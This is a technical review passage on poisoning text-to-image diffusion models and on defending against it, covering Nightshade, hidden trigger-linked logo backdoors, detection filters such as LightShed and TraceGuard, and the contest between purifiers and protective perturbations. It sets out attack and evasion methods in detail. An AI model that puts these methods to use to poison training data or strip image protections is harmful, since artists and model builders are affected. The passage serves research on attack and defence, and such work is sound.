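Poisoning one word also affects related words. Martin and colleagues give the example of "dog", where the damage spreads to "wolf" and "puppy", and attribute this to shared structure in how the model represents related concepts. The network that encodes the prompt gives related words similar vectors, so a denoiser that has learned to produce a cat from the vector for "dog" will respond similarly to nearby vectors. A user therefore cannot avoid the poison by choosing a synonym.

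*On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023), by a separate team, reports the same effect in models poisoned so that harmless prompts would produce unsafe pictures. The poisoning also affected prompts that the researchers had not targeted. This spread is useful to artists who want to deter training, but here it often gave the attack away. To find out why it happened, the researchers had the clean model generate 100 pictures for each prompt, converted the pictures into vectors with an image-captioning network called BLIP, and compared the vectors. They link the spread to the similarity between concepts.

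Poisoning many concepts at once can damage a model's output in general, even for prompts that contain no poisoned word. This happened when Nightshade's developers poisoned about 250 concepts in one model. At 50 images per concept, that would be 12,500 poisoned images beside 100,000 clean ones, or one image in nine. This is a far larger share than a single attack uses, and getting it into a commercial model's training data would take a great deal of coordination.

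Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They treat training as a matching problem, in which the layers that combine text with pictures have to align the relations among words with the relations among images. The words "dog" and "wolf" are close in meaning, and their pictures are normally similar too. If the training data pair "dog" with cats and "wolf" with handbags, the model has to match similar words to very different pictures. Ding and colleagues measure how hard the matching is with a quantity they call alignment difficulty, which rises as more concepts are poisoned. Past some point, the model maps meaningful prompts to meaningless images.

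*Awakening the Hydra* (2026) presents an attack meant to plant many hidden concepts in one model without causing the same collapse. It attributes the collapse to contradictory training signals. One word can be paired with several incompatible images, whose gradients then compete, and the image regions that different poisoned words control can overlap. These conflicts don't depend on how natural the individual images are, so a set of 250 mislabelled concepts, all with real photographs, should create them too.

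### The DeepFloyd result

DeepFloyd works in pixel space, so it has no image encoder to attack. Xue and Chen found that perturbations of up to 16/255 hardly disturbed its edits, but Nightshade reports that its poison samples worked on the model. Both results can be true, because the experiments differ in almost every respect.

Xue and Chen kept DeepFloyd's weights fixed, optimised each perturbation to raise the noise-prediction error, and tested whether the model could still reconstruct the picture. A good denoiser can do that by ignoring the perturbation. Nightshade's developers instead trained the model on the perturbed pictures, so the training loss penalised it for leaving the perturbation out. They then had it generate images from pure noise, using only a text prompt.

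Training also differs from editing in that it uses every noise level, including the lowest, whereas an edit begins by adding noise much larger than the perturbation. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the noise at the first step has a standard deviation of only 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, while a perturbation of 16/255 is about 0.125 on that scale. Noise this small does not hide the perturbation, so the denoiser learns from it.

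These differences remove the contradiction, but they don't explain how the poison works. In a latent model, the encoder can give a perturbed image of a dog a code that resembles a cat's, and the denoiser then learns to produce such codes for the word "dog". A pixel-space model learns only from the pixels, so if it fitted the poisoned images perfectly, it would draw dogs with a faint pattern, not cats. DeepFloyd's first stage also works at 64 by 64 pixels. Shrinking a 512 by 512 image to that size averages each block of 64 pixels into one, which would cancel much of any fine pattern.

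The perturbation may change features inside the denoiser, as in the attack by Shih and colleagues on pixel-space models, and training may link the word to those features well before the model fits the pixels closely. Alternatively, the surviving smooth part of the perturbation may have more effect than expected from its size. Generating pictures at several points during the poisoned training would help to decide between these explanations. If the first is right, the cats should appear early and then give way to dogs with a pattern. Until someone explains the result, it supports the claim that pixel-space models can be poisoned more strongly than it supports any explanation of how.

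### Filters that compare images with captions

People who assemble training sets already discard a lot of data for reasons unrelated to poisoning, and one common method, the alignment filter, also catches crude poisons. It uses CLIP to score how well each image matches its caption and drops low-scoring pairs, such as a photograph of a cat captioned "a dog on a beach". A Nightshade image captioned as a dog usually passes, because CLIP still scores the picture as a good match for "dog".

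This depends on CLIP and the image model responding differently to the perturbation. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the perturbations used against DreamBooth move portraits away from the word "person" in CLIP's feature space, so an alignment filter might catch some of them. An attacker who knows which filter the trainer uses could also add its score to the optimisation.

A loss-based filter uses a model trained on trusted data to measure the noise-prediction error on each new image-caption pair, then drops the pairs with the highest error. Nightshade images tend to have high error because their features do not fit their captions. But when Nightshade's developers tried this, enough poisons remained to keep most of the attack's effect. A filter that catches half of 100 poisons leaves 50, which was enough for a success rate of 70 to 80 per cent. The filter also drops clean pictures of things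 that were rare in the model's training data, because the model makes large errors on them.

The developers also considered tracking how often each concept appears, because a sudden surge of dog pictures could be an attack. That would work only if the mix of subjects in new data stayed about the same, and a new film or fashion can cause a surge too. Also, 50 extra images would hardly change the count for a common word.

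*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports results on a similar problem at a later stage of training, when a model learns from pairs of pictures which one people prefer. The attack perturbs the preferred picture so that its features resemble a concept absent from the prompt. The statistical filter that looked most promising measured how far each picture's features lay from the clean average, allowing for how the features normally vary. Given one poisoned and one clean picture, it ranked the poisoned one as more suspicious 81 per cent of the time. But with the threshold set to discard 1 per cent of clean pictures, it caught only 6.4 per cent of the poisoned ones. A filter for a large training set has to work at low false-positive rates, so average rankings of this kind are a poor guide to whether it would help.

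### Recaptioning

If captions from the web are unreliable, a trainer can replace them all with captions generated by another model. This repairs mislabelled pairs but does much less against Nightshade, whose captions were correct to begin with. For a perturbed image of a dog, the captioner generates "dog" again, which restores the pairing that the poison needs. Nightshade's developers found that recaptioning lowered their success rate only slightly. In *The Alignment Illusion*, likewise, new annotators who did not know about the attack reproduced the intended label for 92 per cent of the poisoned pairs.

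Recaptioning has since become standard to improve quality. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) reports that current image models train on millions of internet images with detailed captions from vision-language models, which write text about pictures. A perturbation can therefore poison the caption instead of the image's features, by making the captioner describe something that isn't there. The image model then trains on an ordinary-looking picture with a false description.

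Wu and colleagues fooled commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft more than 73 per cent of the time without access to their weights. This attack produces mislabelled image-caption pairs, so it should have the same weaknesses as other mislabelling. An attacker may need hundreds of images to change a concept, and a filter that compares image and caption with a different network could detect the mismatch. Wu and colleagues found that defences can work, but that an attacker who knows about them can evade them. They expect the contest between attackers and defenders to lower the quality of training data and raise the cost of building models.

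### LightShed

All of these filters look for a mismatch between an image and its caption or its neighbours. A trainer can also look for the perturbation itself. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that anyone can download Glaze and Nightshade. A trainer can run them on clean images to make any number of examples, then subtract each clean image from its perturbed version to get the exact perturbation.

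LightShed uses these examples to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then builds an output from the compressed form. Autoencoders usually reproduce the image. This one has to suppress the image's content and output only an estimate $\hat\delta$ of the perturbation. Martin and colleagues describe the rest of the procedure. LightShed computes the Shannon entropy of the estimate,

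$$H(\hat\delta)=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the estimate's values that equal the $i$-th possible value. If the entropy is above a threshold, LightShed flags the image and subtracts the estimate to get a repaired one, $x-\hat\delta$.

A clean image should give an almost blank estimate. If every value is zero, the entropy is 0. If half the values are zero, a quarter are $+4$ and a quarter are $-4$, the entropy is 1.5 bits. Martin and colleagues also say that LightShed relies on perturbations having *low* entropy, meaning low compared with the images that contain them. This regularity makes perturbations easy for a network to learn. They are still less regular than a blank map, which is why LightShed flags high entropy values.

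LightShed detected 99.98 per cent of Nightshade images and flagged none of the clean ones. At that rate, a poisoner would have to submit about 250,000 images to get 50 past the detector. LightShed largely solves the poisoning problem for trainers who run it, at least against the published version of Nightshade.

A detector with a perfect score on 1,000 clean images could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.3 per cent, which would be 1.8 million images in a set of 600 million. A trainer could easily do without that many if the losses were spread evenly across types of image, but they might not be. In tests by Martin and colleagues, LightShed also flagged most images with patches of Gaussian noise, so scans of grainy film or photographs taken in poor light could be removed more often than others.

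Foerster and colleagues also report that LightShed generalises across perturbation techniques, so a single model can recognise several. It does better in this respect than the detector of Lorenz and colleagues, which transferred poorly to unforeseen attacks on classifiers. But the tools for protecting images tend to resemble one another, and Martin and colleagues found that LightShed missed their smoother noise entirely. A new tool whose perturbations looked different could well escape detection until the trainer had examples of it. Over time the trainer has the advantage, because developers can change a tool but not the pictures that artists have already published. The University of Cambridge puts the downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at almost nine million.

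If a trainer detects protected images and drops them, most artists get what they wanted, since the model never learns from their work. Nightshade's developers present it as a deterrent to companies that ignore requests not to use an image. Removing the perturbation is the greater threat to artists, because the trainer can then use the image anyway. Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed removes Nightshade effectively. Trainers may not need a detector for this, as *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) reports that ordinary image-to-image models removed several kinds of perturbation when given a text prompt. According to LightShed's project page, its code is available only for research and on request, which slows copying but would not stop a company from building something similar.

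### Poisons without pixel noise

A poisoned image may contain nothing that LightShed could subtract. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) poisoned training sets with small logos that blend into the scene, such as a print on a backpack. They first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on pictures of a toy in many places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. The toy then appeared in every output shown in the paper, including a campfire scene whose prompt had nothing to do with toys. If an object recurs in training images but is never described in their captions, a model apparently learns it as a general feature of pictures.

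To hide a logo in existing images, an attacker first fine-tunes an image model to draw it. The model then edits each picture repeatedly, with very little noise and the prompt "logo pasted on it", and a detector locates where the logo appears. The model redraws only that region of the original, in the original's style, until the detector recognises the logo. A final pass at higher magnification sharpens the details, and the captions stay the same.

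These changes are fairly large by the usual measures. The typical mean squared difference from the original was about 0.0033 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1), more than three times that of a perturbation of 8/255 at every pixel. The average LPIPS distance was about 0.1, twice the usual budget in Glaze. But the change is concentrated in one place and looks like something a camera could have recorded. People who saw 25 poisoned pictures mixed with 25 originals rejected few of the poisoned ones as manipulated. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, rejected poisoned pictures only slightly more often than originals. Both the people and GPT-4o easily spotted logos that Jang and colleagues had pasted in at random.

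An alignment filter also lets these images through, because a small logo barely changes how well a picture matches its caption. Recaptioning might help if the new captions mentioned the logo, since the model could learn to draw it only on request. But the captioner might also miss a logo too subtle for a human viewer to notice.

The table shows how often the logo appeared in pictures from the poisoned models. The first two columns give results for ordinary prompts, with models trained on general pictures or on tarot cards. For the other two, the researchers tied the logo to a trigger and included that trigger in the prompts. The trigger was either a phrase they had added to the captions or the word "backpack".

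| Share of images poisoned | General pictures | Tarot cards | "4K, high quality" | "Backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | – | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | – | – | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | – | – | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% | – | – |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% | – | – |

Without a trigger, an attacker must poison a quarter of the training set to get the logo into a tenth of the generated pictures. That is plausible for a fine-tuning set downloaded from a sharing site, the scenario Jang and colleagues describe, but not for a set of hundreds of millions of images. A trigger reduces the requirement because of concept sparsity, as the logo then competes only with the images for one word or phrase. Quality did not drop enough to reveal the attack in either data set. The match between prompts and pictures fell from 0.314 to 0.313, and the likeness to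 the tarot style fell from 0.880 to 0.872.

The attack also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX. Jang and colleagues did not have to optimise anything against these models, because the logo is part of the picture and any model that learns from the picture can learn it. The poisoned images look natural and probably lie on or very near the natural-image manifold. Models trained on a poisoned model's output also drew the logo.

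### Looking at the whole set

A logo that looks normal in a single picture is suspicious when it appears in hundreds of unrelated ones. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could identify the repeated logo when they showed it several images together and asked about the set. Once it had detected the logo in one picture, it kept detecting it in others. They consider this method too expensive for routine use and leave a cheaper version to later work.

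*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters training data using a related idea. A few poisoned examples can change a model only if they push it in the same direction, which requires them to share a pattern. An attacker can make each example look normal, but cannot remove the shared pattern without weakening the attack. TraceGuard therefore compares every example with the rest of the set. One measure is how similar an image's caption is to the captions of the images most like it. Others are based on whether phrases recur across the set, or whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit the captions of similar images better. TraceGuard ranks all the examples on each measure, looks for those that rank high on several, and uses the rankings to decide how many to remove.

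Across 19 kinds of attack, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4 per cent of the poisons and 5.4 per cent of the clean examples. After training on the remaining data, the attack succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time in 13 of the 19 cases. But these attacks targeted models that match images with text or write about images, not diffusion models. TraceGuard also judges similarity with fixed, general-purpose networks. If such a network represents a Nightshade image as an ordinary dog, the image's neighbours will be other dogs with similar captions, and TraceGuard will find no mismatch. It may also miss a small logo added to a picture with an unchanged caption, because its measures detect repeated phrases or images and captions whose neighbours disagree, and the logo may cause neither.

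Li and colleagues report that TraceGuard fails against some attackers who know how it works, and that it removes clean examples even from sets without poisons. A 5.4 per cent loss from a batch of 100,000 pairs is about 5,400 good images. Unusual but harmless examples can get extreme scores, so the filter may mostly remove images of rare subjects. Rare words would then have even fewer clean images, and a poisoner who got past the filter would need fewer poisons to change what a model generates for those words.

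## Removing perturbations, and perturbations built to survive removal

If a perturbation works by pushing an image off the natural-image manifold, a good model of natural images should undo the damage by moving the image back. Purification tests this idea and often succeeds, with some methods making edits of a perturbed image nearly as good as edits of a clean one. But compression and shrinking, which use no model of natural images, can also remove much of the effect, while some diffusion models leave the damage in place. Success seems to depend mostly on whether the purifier shares the weakness that the perturbation exploits. Image owners can design perturbations to survive a particular kind of processing, but they have to publish the image before they know which kind a model user will choose.

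### Compression and filters

JPEG compression represents each small block of an image as a mix of coarse and fine wave patterns and stores the fine ones less precisely. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels. Both discard fine detail, so a perturbation that varies from pixel to pixel loses much of its strength.

Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, tested six protective perturbations on 2,100 inpainting tasks. All six had a budget of 16/255 and were optimised against Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers measured the FID between edits of the perturbed photographs and edits of the clean ones, so a lower FID means less remaining damage. JPEG compression lowered the FID from 79 to 38 for AdvPaint and from 53 to 29 for DiffusionGuard, but only from 60 to 50 for AdvDM. Compressing clean photographs before editing gives an FID of 14, so a purifier is unlikely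 to do better than that.

Xue and Chen found almost no benefit from JPEG. Edits of clean pictures had an FID of 166, while edits of pictures perturbed with AdvDM had an FID of 297 without compression and 296 with it. Cropping and resizing lowered the AdvDM figure to 210, but made edits worse (from 221 to 271) for perturbations optimised to lower the noise-prediction error. The two studies used different editing tasks and reference images, and the effect of JPEG depends on the compression strength, so their results may disagree only because of their setups.

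Filters can also restore fine-tuning. In *Fragile by Design*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) smoothed perturbed portraits with two standard edge-preserving filters, then trained DreamBooth on the results. For one prompt, a detector found no face in 90 per cent of the generated pictures when the training portraits carried ASPL perturbations, 30 per cent when the perturbed portraits had been filtered, and 13 per cent when the portraits were clean. Filtering raised the average similarity to the real person only from 0.19 to 0.31, compared with 0.44 for clean training, so some protection remained. These figures come from 30 pictures of one person, though the researchers report the same trend for others.

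Because such simple processing works at all, successful purification by a diffusion model is weak evidence for the off-manifold explanation. The model might just be blurring the perturbation away. The explanation more distinctively predicts that a good image model should remove the perturbation while keeping the image's own fine detail.

### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure (2022), first used to defend image classifiers, mixes the perturbed image with Gaussian noise, as in diffusion training. A pretrained pixel-space diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, without a prompt. This is in effect a weak image edit with no requested change. The noise drowns out the perturbation, and the denoiser fills in plausible detail in place of whatever the noise hid.

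A single large dose of noise can distort a face or the texture of a painting. GrIDPure therefore uses small doses many times over. It cuts the image into overlapping tiles, purifies each one, averages the overlaps, and blends the purified image $\tilde x_i$ with the current image $x_i$:

$$x_{i+1}=(1-\gamma)\,\tilde x_i+\gamma\,x_i.$$

A larger $\gamma$ keeps more of the current image in each round.

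Xue and Chen's own method, PDM-Pure, applies the same principle with DeepFloyd, a much stronger pixel-space model. They say that for it to work, the perturbation must look unlike the model's training data and the model must represent natural images well. The table shows the FID of edits after other kinds of processing, for perturbations with a budget of 16/255.

| Processing before the edit | AdvDM | PhotoGuard | Mist |
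|---|---|---|---|
| None | 297 | 375 | 372 |
| JPEG compression | 296 | 359 | 351 |
| Cropping and resizing | 210 | 295 | 289 |
| Purification by a latent diffusion model | 300 | 385 | 380 |
| GrIDPure | 200 | 220 | 230 |

PDM-Pure lowered the FID for AdvDM to 161, about the same as the 166 for clean pictures, and Xue and Chen report that it also worked best against the other perturbations. They attribute GrIDPure's weaker results to its weaker diffusion model. That is plausible, but PDM-Pure also shrinks a 512 by 512 picture to 256 by 256, gives the model an even smaller copy as a guide, and enlarges the result. Cropping and resizing alone lowered AdvDM's FID to 210, so some of PDM-Pure's success probably comes from the shrinking.

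The latent purifier's failure is more informative about the off-manifold idea. The purifier started with the same perturbed pictures, at the same distance from the natural-image manifold, and made the edits slightly worse. Denoising theory predicts this failure if the encoder has already mapped the picture to a wrong but plausible latent code, a problem that pixel-space models avoid.

### Back to the manifold, but not to the original

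In tests with classifiers, Liu and Wei found that purification moved perturbed images further from the clean originals rather than back towards them. They perturbed small CIFAR-10 photographs by up to 8/255 per pixel, which put them an average straight-line distance of 1.08 from the originals. Purification in the style of DiffPure increased the distance to 3.64, and a sampler that adds no fresh noise while denoising increased it to 2.81. The structural similarity to the original also fell, from 0.965 to 0.796. Images with random perturbations also moved further away.

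The classifier nevertheless recognised many more of the purified images, probably because the added distance consists mostly of new fine detail that the model generated and nobody optimised to mislead the classifier. The purified images were also closer to the clean ones as a set, with a lower FID. However, when Liu and Wei compared purification methods, a lower FID did not consistently go with better accuracy under attack.

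Randomness explains most of the movement. Liu and Wei took many slightly altered versions of one image, all within a radius of about 1.00, and purified them. With different random noise for each version, the results spread out to a radius of 3.28. With the same noise for every version, they shrank to a radius of 0.24. The measure of shrinkage for a perturbation $\eta$ is

$$\frac{\left\|f(x_0+\eta)-f(x_0)\right\|}{\|\eta\|},$$

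where $f$ is purification with fixed noise and $x_0$ is the clean image. The perturbed image therefore moves towards $f(x_0)$, the purified version of the clean image, and not towards $x_0$ itself.

This shrinkage predicts how well purification protects a classifier. Adding more noise before denoising lowered the ratio from 0.55 to 0.20 and raised the classifier's accuracy under attack from 0.1 to 35 per cent. In these tests, the random noise was fixed and the attacker knew it. Results from different samplers fell on the same curve. Mixing in the noise shrinks differences by only about a tenth, so the denoising causes most of the shrinkage.

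Liu and Wei conclude that purification shrinks off-manifold differences and largely preserves on-manifold ones. This agrees with the theorems about denoising, partly because of how they define the terms. They call a direction off-manifold if the learned score changes steeply along it, and that steep change makes the denoiser shrink differences in that direction. In their measurements, a random perturbation shrinks quickly at first and then hardly at all, as expected if what remains lies in directions the model preserves. These results don't show whether moving in those directions produces other plausible photographs. Liu and Wei leave latent diffusion models to future work.

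### How much noise to add

More noise removes more of the perturbation but also more of the picture. This trade-off appears in the version of the line example where real images also vary slightly across the line. For noise of variance $h$, denoising keeps a fraction $0.01/(0.01+h)$ of a displacement across the line, as before, and $1/(1+h)$ of one along it.

| Noise level (standard deviation) | Kept across the line | Kept along the line |
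|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | almost 100% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 80% |
| 1 | 1% | 50% |

The middle column shows how an off-manifold perturbation shrinks. The last column shows how much remains of whatever distinguishes this picture from the average one, such as the shape of a particular person's nose. A noise level of 0.2 would remove most of the perturbation and little of that detail. The choice is not so clear for real images, because a densely textured picture varies naturally in almost every direction, and a purifier cannot easily separate its texture from the perturbation.

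In the DreamBooth experiments of Chen and colleagues, GrIDPure restored the person's likeness almost completely, with a similarity of 0.66 compared with 0.69 for clean training. But the generated pictures scored 46 on BRISQUE, an automatic measure of picture quality on which lower is better. Training on the perturbed portraits without purification scored 37, DiffPure scored 11, and clean training scored 7. Chen and colleagues suggest that GrIDPure purified the portraits too much.

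A purified image can also be close to the original and still contain some of the perturbation. Zhao and colleagues compared GrIDPure with their own purifier, EditorClean, on photographs perturbed with Mist. GrIDPure's results were closer to the clean photographs, with an LPIPS of 0.25 versus 0.30, but editing them produced worse images, with an FID of 38 versus 30. Small remnants of an optimised perturbation can evidently harm edits more than larger, unoptimised errors do.

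### Restoring consistency

IMPRESS relies on a side effect of attacks on the encoder. Encoding and then decoding a perturbed image changes it noticeably, while a natural image stays nearly the same. According to Zhao and colleagues, IMPRESS repeatedly adjusts the perturbed image to reduce this change.

The toy encoder $z=u+10v$ shows why this could work. Its decoder turns $z$ into $(z,0)$, so the squared mismatch for an image $(u,v)$ is

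$$(u-(u+10v))^2+v^2=101v^2.$$

The perturbed image $(0,0.06)$ decodes to $(0.6,0)$, which is a natural image but the wrong one, so replacing the perturbed image with its decoded version would make the damage permanent. The mismatch does not depend on $u$, so reducing it by gradient descent changes only $v$ and returns the image to $(0,0)$.

Real encoders behave less ideally. The table gives the FID of edits in tests by Zhao and colleagues. VAE-Trans and EditorClean are their own methods.

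| Perturbation | No purification | JPEG | IMPRESS | GrIDPure | VAE-Trans | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 60 | 50 | 69 | 42 | 40 | 25 |
| AdvPaint | 79 | 38 | 89 | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| DiffusionGuard | 53 | 29 | 45 | 37 | 26 | 20 |
| Mist | 72 | 47 | 94 | 38 | 34 | 30 |
| PhotoGuard | 70 | 47 | 82 | 39 | 34 | 34 |
| Score distillation | 43 | 39 | 52 | 34 | 31 | 22 |

IMPRESS made edits worse for every perturbation except DiffusionGuard. Zhao and colleagues blame excessive noise and errors that build up over repeated encoding and decoding. If that were the whole explanation, IMPRESS should also spoil edits of clean photographs, but those had an FID of only 17 after IMPRESS. It seems more likely that the optimisation often settles on an image that is consistent but wrong. The toy example avoids this only because its encoder is simple.

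VAE-Trans keeps the decoder and retrains the encoder to give photographs with added random noise the same codes as the clean originals. This lowered the FID for all six perturbations, which fits the view that the encoder's oversensitivity causes much of the damage. Nobody optimised a perturbation against the new encoder, so it may still be vulnerable to attack.

### Purifying with a different model

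EditorClean uses FLUX, a latent diffusion model with a transformer as its denoiser, to redraw a perturbed photograph without the perturbation. Zhao and colleagues adapted FLUX using photographs with only random noise added, without any protective perturbations. EditorClean had the lowest FID for five of the six perturbations and nearly tied with VAE-Trans on PhotoGuard. The purified photographs worked about as well in Stable Diffusion 2.0 as in version 1.5, although edits of them still differed somewhat from edits of the clean photographs.

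Zhao and colleagues point out that a perturbation that fails to fool a second classifier stays in the image and can still fool the first, whereas an image generator that isn't fooled can produce a new copy of the picture without the perturbation. After one successful purification, anyone can edit that copy with any model, including the one the owner optimised against.

A user may not need a purpose-built purifier to remove a perturbation. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* tested general image models, guided only by a short text instruction, in eight case studies of six schemes that hide patterns in images. Only one of the six, Mist, is a protective perturbation against diffusion models. Another disrupts an older kind of image generator, and the rest are watermarks or hidden marks for tracing an image's use. The study therefore provides broader evidence about hidden patterns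 in general than about the perturbations discussed here.

To test Mist, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 19 Van Gogh paintings perturbed with it. CLIP placed Van Gogh among the three most likely styles for 1.3 per cent of the generated pictures. That share rose to 48 per cent when the paintings were first processed with a specialised removal method, and to 75 per cent when they were processed with FLUX. FLUX also cut the detection rate of SIREN, a mark designed to survive fine-tuning, from 100 to 1.6 per cent. It reduced detection of VINE, a watermark made of coarse patterns, only to 88 per cent. Cropping away 0.7 per cent of the picture lowered VINE's detection rate to 7 per cent, because most of the pattern lay near the edges.

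The researchers conclude that latent models remove protections better than pixel-space models do, which seems to contradict Xue and Chen. Part of the difference is picture quality. DiffPure and FLUX removed one watermark about equally well (detection rates of 28 and 26 per cent), but FLUX preserved much more of the picture (SSIM of 0.78, compared with 0.31). The latent models in the case studies were also mostly newer and larger, and most of the patterns had not been optimised against their encoders. Xue and Chen's perturbations targeted Stable Diffusion, and their latent purifier probably had the same or a similar weakness. On this reading, a latent model can purify an image well if the perturbation does not disrupt its encoder.

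Removing the perturbation did not always require a model of natural images. In the case study of perturbed faces, simple blurring made 63 per cent of them recognisable again, compared with 48 per cent for DiffPure and 78 per cent for Stable Diffusion 3.

### Perturbations aimed at the purifier

An owner who expects purification can account for it when optimising the perturbation. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* considers two ways to do this. If $P$ is the purifier, the owner could make $P(x+\delta)$ as close as possible to $x+\delta$, so that the perturbation survives, or as far from it as possible, so that purification itself spoils the image. The researchers chose the second because the purifier's random noise moves an image much further than the perturbation does, as Liu and Wei also found, and this makes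 it nearly impossible to steer the result to a precise point.

Purifiers are hard to attack even so. Their weights stay fixed, so the perturbation cannot teach them anything wrong, as it can in fine-tuning. They also start from a low noise level, at which an image's overall structure is already settled, which leaves only the fine detail open to attack. The researchers' method, AntiPure, therefore concentrates on fine detail. It raises the loss

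$$L_{\text{noise}}+\tfrac12\,e^{\bar\alpha_t-1}L_{\text{fine}}+\tfrac12\exp\left(-\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t')-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right\|^2\right).$$

The first term is the usual noise-prediction error. $L_{\text{fine}}$ measures the strength of the finest patterns in the denoiser's estimate of the clean image, and its weight grows as the noise level falls. The last term is largest when the denoiser produces the same output for the correct step $t$ as for a wrong step $t'$, and so no longer adapts to the noise level.

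The researchers purified perturbed portraits with GrIDPure for different numbers of rounds and then trained DreamBooth on them. Training on unperturbed, unpurified portraits gave an FID of 37 and an identity score of 0.69.

| GrIDPure rounds | ASPL: FID | ASPL: identity | AntiPure: FID | AntiPure: identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 125 | 0.60 | 54 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 85 | 0.64 | 60 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 81 | 0.65 | 69 | 0.61 |
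| 40 | 77 | 0.64 | 78 | 0.60 |

More purification weakened ASPL but strengthened AntiPure, presumably because each round added more unwanted fine detail. A trainer who does not know which perturbation an image carries therefore does not know how long to purify, but can try several settings and keep the one that gives the best pictures.

AntiPure's advantage is also small. After 40 rounds of purification, the two perturbations gave almost the same FID. Without a figure for clean portraits purified for 40 rounds, we can't tell how much of the damage comes from GrIDPure itself. The generated faces still resembled the person. The AntiPure paper accepts that the method may not hide someone's identity and aims instead to make fakes easier to recognise. Its main results assume that the owner knows the purifier's weights.

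The theory also suggests that if purification removes off-manifold changes, the owner should make on-manifold ones instead. Devulapally and colleagues try this by altering the noise from which a diffusion model redraws the image. They name DiffPure as one of the strongest methods such an image must withstand, and they report an average robustness gain of about 10 per cent across five adversarial settings.

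The line example suggests how an on-manifold perturbation should behave as DiffPure starts from more noise and so takes more steps. A shift along the line keeps 96 per cent of its size at a noise level of 0.2 and half at a level of 1. At that higher level, the model also loses half of what made the picture distinctive, so a purified portrait would be a poor guide to the person's face. But an on-manifold change produces a different plausible picture, and the owner has to keep the change small enough that people who know the subject do not mind it.

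The paper that introduced the off-the-shelf removal method also tested perturbations designed to resist it, made by running the image model during the optimisation. The perturbation for faces survived removal in only 17 per cent of 17 test images, and SIREN survived in none. For the faces, the loss stopped improving after a few updates, which suggests that the image model kept removing the changes the optimiser made.

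### Perturbations that survive resizing

Resizing is the processing an image's owner can most reliably expect. Phones and cameras produce photographs of 10 to 30 million pixels, while current editors shrink their input to between 0.25 and 4 million. A 12-megapixel photograph may therefore shrink by a factor of 1.7 to 7.1 in each direction. If a perturbation spreads its energy evenly over coarse and fine patterns, shrinking by a factor of $s$ keeps only $1/s^2$ of the energy, or one sixteenth for a factor of 4.

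Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, set out the owner's problem as a worst case. Let $R_s$ be shrinking by a factor of $s$ and $E$ the encoder. The relative change in the code is

$$D_s(\delta)=\frac{\left\|E(R_s(x+\delta))-E(R_s x)\right\|}{\left\|E(R_s x)\right\|},$$

and the owner wants to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\min_s\;D_s(\delta).$$

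The usual remedy is to average the loss over random sizes, but the resulting perturbation can work well at medium sizes and poorly at the smallest and largest. SRIM, a method from Guo and colleagues, covers the whole range with a few fixed sizes and at each update favours the one where the code has moved least. It needs only one shrunken copy per update, so it takes about as much computation as averaging.

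Tests of SRIM used 160 photographs, a budget of 4/255, two instructions and factors from 2 to 8. On the smallest FLUX.2 editor, edits of perturbed and clean photographs differed by an LPIPS of at least 0.46 at every size. The best published method, Mist with averaging, fell to 0.19 at the size where it did worst. On FLUX.2-dev, a much larger editor with the same encoder, the lowest scores were 0.39 for SRIM and 0.17 for Mist with averaging.

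Most of this gain comes from the loss, not the treatment of size. SRIM's loss already reached 0.38 on the smaller editor with averaging instead of the worst-case rule. That loss pushes the code as far as possible from the original, while Mist pulls it towards a chosen pattern. SRIM is also easier to see than Mist at the same per-pixel budget (an LPIPS distance from the clean photograph of 0.21, compared with 0.15), probably because patterns coarse enough to survive shrinking are harder to hide. When Guo and colleagues matched the two for visibility, SRIM still disrupted edits about twice as much as Mist.

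A perturbation that survives resizing can still be weakened by other processing. On 40 photographs, JPEG compression reduced SRIM's worst-case score from 0.40 to 0.15, and random noise followed by JPEG reduced it to 0.08, about the same as Mist. Encoding and decoding the image with the encoder that SRIM targets left the score at 0.40, as expected from the toy example, because that step writes the wrong code back into the pixels. None of these tests used a diffusion model or a general image-to-image model as the purifier.

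### Publishing first

An owner has to choose a perturbation before publishing the image, while a model user chooses a purifier afterwards. If $M(\delta,P)$ is the damage that remains after purifier $P$, the owner's problem is

$$\max_\delta\;\min_P\;M(\delta,P),$$

where the minimum covers every purifier that the user might try, including those that nobody has invented yet. The user can also run several and keep the best result. A perturbation that defeats nine purifiers out of ten therefore protects the image only from people who do not try the tenth.

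The purifier's random noise adds to the user's advantage. In Liu and Wei's experiments, a purified CIFAR-10 classifier kept an accuracy of 72 per cent under attack when the attacker did not know the noise, and 24 per cent when the attacker did. Averaging the attack over many possible draws of the noise lowered the accuracy to 59 per cent. The 24 per cent figure is the most informative measure of the classifier's robustness. An image's owner is in a weaker position than the attacker who knew the noise, because the purifier draws its noise after the image is online. The owner can at best average over the possible draws.

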